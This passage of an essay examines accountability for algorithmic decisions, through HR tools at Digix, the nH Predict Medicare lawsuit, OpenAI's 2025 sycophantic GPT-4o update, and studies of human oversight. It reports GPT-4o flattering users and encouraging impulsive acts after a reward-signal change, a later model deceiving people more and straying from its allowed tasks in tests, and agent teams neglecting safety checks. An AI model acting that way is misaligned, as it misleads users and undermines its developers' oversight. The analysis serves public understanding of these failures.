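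Human resources staff insisted on explanations, so the data scientists chose fairly simple methods that they could describe to employees. When employees complained that some suggested courses were irrelevant, the project team sent everybody a document explaining how the tool worked. When they complained that too many were in English, the data scientists blamed the catalogue. The explanations were supposed to help people challenge the tool. But because employees and recruiters now knew how the suggestions arose and were free to ignore them, the data scientists could argue that anyone who followed a bad one was responsible for the decision.

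This hardly matters for an employee, who loses half an hour to a dull course. Recruiters are in a worse position. If the tool rejects two-thirds of 100,000 CVs and a recruiter needs a minute to check each rejection, the checking takes about 1,100 hours a year, which is the time the tool was meant to save. Blaming recruiters for not reading those CVs means blaming them for using the tool as intended. Applicants had even less protection, because nobody told them about the software. One data scientist explained that the only issue with applicants was being able to show non-discrimination if somebody appealed.

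Coron and Porcher studied one firm, interviewed no lawyers or recruiters, and relied heavily on a colleague of the people they describe. Both tools were simple by present standards. The study can't show how common this behaviour is, but it complicates Stark's hopes for lateral accountability. Several occupational groups at Digix justified their standards to one another, and some could block a choice they disliked, but on the whole they still preferred to leave responsibility for the result with somebody else.

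### The nH Predict lawsuit

Medicare is the American government's health insurance, mainly for people over 65. About half of its members choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer to cover them. After a hospital stay, some patients move to a nursing facility, where the insurer pays for as long as they need skilled care every day. UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, manages these stays through its subsidiary naviHealth. A naviHealth program called nH Predict estimates, among other things, how many days a patient will need by comparing her with earlier patients.

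In their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), eight patients or their representatives allege that UnitedHealth let this estimate replace doctors' judgement. They also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed those who deviated. The health news outlet STAT had reported the target from internal documents, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*. UnitedHealth denies both allegations, most recently in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September.

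No court has decided whether the target existed. One per cent of a 20-day stay is less than five hours, so a manager could sensibly apply such a target only to totals. Suppose a coordinator looks after 50 patients whose predicted stays add up to 1,000 days. She would meet the target if they stayed between 990 and 1,010 days in total. If one patient fell and needed another 15 days, she would have to find at least five days among the other 49. She could still approve every extra day a patient needed, but each approval would make the target harder to meet.

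UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes a different process. About 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If a coordinator can't tell whether Medicare's rules cover a stay, one of about 122 doctors reviews the case individually, without relying on nH Predict. The software's estimate helps coordinators plan, for example by ordering safety equipment for the patient's home in time. It also helps them choose when to review whether a stay should continue, although the company says they set these dates by their own clinical judgement. So even on UnitedHealth's account, the software can influence when someone first considers whether a patient should leave.

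Both sides have used figures that are weaker evidence than they seem. The patients say that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate, because patients who appeal a refusal usually win. They also say that only about 0.2 per cent of people appeal, a figure from a study of a different kind of insurance. If both figures applied here, 10,000 refusals would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and nobody would know how many of the other 9,980 refusals were mistakes.

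In a July letter to UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) wrote that the company had reversed 99.7 per cent of its refusals of admission to nursing facilities when patients or their doctors appealed. The figure reflects badly on the company's initial decisions, but it isn't evidence about nH Predict, because the data came from June 2024 and UnitedHealth says its coordinators stopped using the tool for admissions in May 2023. An earlier government audit sampled refusals directly, so its results didn't depend on who appealed. The subcommittee noted in its October 2024 staff report that 13 per cent of the refused requests in that sample met Medicare's rules. The audit covered 2019 and many kinds of care, so its figure isn't an estimate for nH Predict either.

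The trend in refusals is just as hard to interpret. UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital rose from 10.9 per cent in 2020, the year it bought naviHealth, to 22.7 per cent in 2022, according to Fierce Healthcare's *UnitedHealth, CVS and Humana increasingly deploy AI and deny post-acute care claims*. The company replied that the Senate staff had mischaracterised its practices and ignored government rules that require close scrutiny of such care. The pandemic may also have distorted the comparison, because some insurers suspended their checks in parts of the country. UnitedHealthcare doesn't use nH Predict for intensive rehabilitation hospitals, yet it refused 66 per cent of requests for them in June 2024, against an average of 41 per cent at 16 smaller insurers. Cost is a sufficient motive for refusals even without software. In 2022 an average nursing-facility stay cost traditional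 Medicare about $14,650, compared with about $1,907 for 30 days of nursing visits at home.

The senators also reported that insurers may have pressed their employees to follow machine recommendations, while insisting that a human made every final refusal. Both can be true, because a doctor may sign each refusal after a fair look at the file while the software and the staff's targets determine which files reach her and when.

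In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the contract claims because UnitedHealth had promised in its own documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The court can therefore consider who made the decisions, but it will not settle whether the patients needed more care. A patient who wants to argue that a decision was wrong has to use the appeals system, one case at a time, and an appeal can restore her payments without changing the process that stopped them.

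The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March required UnitedHealth to give the patients documents about the purpose of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to supplant doctors' judgement. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins also ordered the company to hand over records of how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators and doctors, along with the papers and membership of its internal AI Review Board. She let it keep the source code, data and medical guidelines private. This was probably a good choice for working out who is responsible, because the code would show how the software reached 17 days for one patient, while the staff records should show what happened to a coordinator who allowed 25.

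In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) expected the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota (2026) has since moved an earlier deadline and invited the parties to propose new dates for others, so a trial may come later. The latest major filing that Georgetown Law lists is a scheduling order of 18 September 2026. The court has not yet decided whether the eight can represent other patients.

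### OpenAI's flattering update

UnitedHealth disputes almost everything its critics say about nH Predict, whereas OpenAI published its own account of a decision it regretted, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025). Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

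Developers train such a model partly with reward signals, which are scores for the quality of its answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If the ratings carry a tenth of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, by 7.7 to 6.3. If they carry 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The order reverses when the ratings pass a third of the total weight, and nothing in either signal indicates that this point is dangerous.

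Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off. They complained about its tone and style but did not mention sycophancy, which OpenAI had no test for. OpenAI had to decide whether their concerns were reason enough to hold back a version that had tested well. It released the version, and later called this "the wrong call".

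Like the nurse who notices the patient's breakfast tray, the testers knew something in a form that the decision rule could not use. Hindsight makes their case look stronger than it was. OpenAI did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If that happened with most updates, a rule that blocked every update they felt uneasy about would have stopped most of them.

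Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as those involving deception or personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers, and explicit approval of each model's behaviour before release.

In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October (Reuters, September 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. According to *The Wall Street Journal*, it deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November and acknowledged that month, in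 *Managing frontier AI risk*, that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

The 2026 decision is good evidence that a safety metric at OpenAI can now outweigh a launch date, and that a named executive will explain why. It doesn't show outsiders whether testers' impressions could now stop a release too, which was the harder promise of 2025. GPT-6.1 Astra failed on measurements, whereas GPT-4o's measurements were good and its testers had only an impression that something was wrong.

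### Whether people can overrule a tool well

Insurers and regulators both put much trust in the human who has the last word. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examined 41 policies that rely on such a person. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. They are poor at telling good advice from bad, and they accept bad advice and reject good advice. The policies also do harm, because an agency can defend a faulty tool by pointing to the official who could have overruled it. Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm, produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and submit both to public review before they start.

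Later experiments support much of this. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, mainly in tasks that required a decision. They still did better than people working without AI, and when the person alone was more accurate than the AI alone, the combination did better than either.

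People also adopt a tool's faults. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job applicants. Without AI, participants chose applicants of different races about equally often, but when AI recommendations favoured one race, they followed the bias up to 90 per cent of the time. Training may not be enough to prevent this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) found that, among doctors who had taken a course on AI, those given AI advice that included deliberate errors scored about 73 per cent on diagnostic cases, compared with 85 per cent for those given sound advice.

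A field trial gives a more favourable picture of human judgement. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024), Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues report a trial in which a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, saw a risk score in randomly chosen cases. The score didn't noticeably improve decisions about cash bail, but the judge did better than the score would have alone. Neither one court nor experiments with volunteers who have nothing at stake can settle the matter, but together they suggest that the value of an override depends on whether the person knows something the tool doesn't.

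Suppose a tool decides 100 patients' cases and gets 10 wrong. A reviewer who sees the same file as the tool overrules it 20 times, in 8 of the wrong cases and 12 of the right ones, which raises the number of mistakes from 10 to 14. Another reviewer, who has met the patients, overrules the tool 8 times. He corrects 6 mistakes and adds 2, which leaves 6. Their manager can't tell who is right and sets a target of 98 per cent agreement with the tool, so each reviewer can overrule it only twice. The target prevents most of the first reviewer's new mistakes, but it also means the second reviewer must leave at least 8 of the tool's mistakes uncorrected.

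### Challenge, duties, reasons and owners

The financial crisis showed American bank regulators the harm that unquestioned models could do. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency told banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", which they defined as "critical analysis by objective, informed parties" who can bring about changes. They held that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence. Challengers need a reason to look for faults, so it helps if they did not build the model and their pay doesn't depend on its approval. They also need to understand the model and have enough authority for its builders to act on what they find.

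These conditions explain several earlier failures. The rating-agency specialists who found a correlation of 0.8 were competent but had no influence over the ratings. OpenAI's testers in 2025 were also competent but had too little influence. Digix's recruiters could influence the decision on each CV, but the tool was meant to save them from reviewing the CVs. If the alleged target existed, naviHealth's coordinators had an incentive not to object.

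Guidance is not legally binding, and a bank can comply on paper by producing a long validation report that changes nothing. In April 2026, the regulators replaced the 2011 guidance with a revised version that is intended mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and does not cover generative AI.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes human oversight a legal duty. Companies that supply "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can understand their limits, avoid trusting them too much, reverse their output and stop them. Organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants, so a tool like Digix's would count. These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as applicant screening, and to 2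 August 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts.

The requirement of authority answers part of Green's criticism, since an overseer with no power to act would not satisfy it. But a recruiter can have full authority over each CV and no time to read it. The duty also concerns individual cases. An overseer who repeatedly overrules scores for the same reason corrects those decisions, but the rule that caused them does not change unless she can raise the problem with whoever sets it.

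Records can provide that route if reviewers write down why they overrule a tool. Somebody can then count the reasons and discover, for instance, that a nursing-stay estimate regularly fails patients who live alone. The danger is that reviewers will agree with the tool because overruling it takes five minutes of typing and agreeing takes one click. An organisation can reduce the imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of agreements. There is some evidence from Kentucky that requiring written reasons does not force people to follow a tool. From 2011 the state's judges had to consult a risk score, and to give a reason if they wanted money bail from defendants whom it rated low or moderate risk. The economist Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that the law increased releases only slightly, and that judges drifted back to their old habits. Apparently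 judges could easily give a reason of a few words every time, and people could learn little from records that brief.

For Medicare Advantage, the American government went further and ranked the standards by law, putting Medicare's criteria for care above cost. Since January 2024, according to the Senate staff report, an insurer may refuse care in a facility after a hospital stay only if the patient does not meet traditional Medicare's criteria for that kind of facility. The insurer can no longer justify a refusal by arguing that a cheaper setting would be enough. People can still disagree about whether a particular patient meets the criteria.

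The simplest remedy is to name an owner for each decision. Jarrahi, Newlands and colleagues, in *Algorithmic management in a work context*, argue that carrying out a tool's suggestions automatically is still a choice by the organisation. Somebody made that choice, and the organisation can name them. The best recent evidence comes from software. In *Aligning AI Teams* (November 2026), Srinivasan and colleagues studied why teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, can behave less safely than a single agent. On software and consulting tasks, much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams checked less, and more often ignored a problem or passed it on. Group chats and mutual criticism did not reliably help, but appointing one agent as safety lead did, as did having a coordinator publish a safety specification.

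The finding is awkward for Stark, who recommends something close to mutual criticism. The agents presumably had no rival professions to defend, so their arguments may have been a poor substitute for those at NetKnowHow. Agents also have no careers to protect, which suggests that the appointment helped by making clear whose job it was to check, not by making anyone fear blame. A person given that job also takes on the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who is blamed for a system they had little control over. A recruiter made responsible for the CV tool's mistakes would be in that position, because she could change neither the score nor the number of CVs she had to review.

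| Remedy | Who can object | What happens to the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Effective challenge | Experts who did not build the model | It stays open as long as they can force changes |
| Duty of human oversight | The person handling the case | It can change one result, but not the standard |
| Recorded reasons | The person handling the case | It stays available to anyone who reads the records |
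| A rule that ranks the standards | People who dispute how the rule applies | It ends, except at the edges |
| Named owner | Anyone who can reach the owner | It ends for that decision |

Remedies that settle a disagreement work best when they follow remedies that let it continue. The online shop could make one manager responsible for version X, with control over the weights and guardrails. The service and legal teams could object in writing before the release, and she would have to answer them by their own standards. She would then decide, and record which objections she had overruled and why. Her appraisal would depend partly on whether her answers proved sound. The other teams could reopen the question after six months, or as soon as an outsider reported a harm that no metric covered. The debt charity would know to write to her, and she would have to reply with more than the revenue figure.
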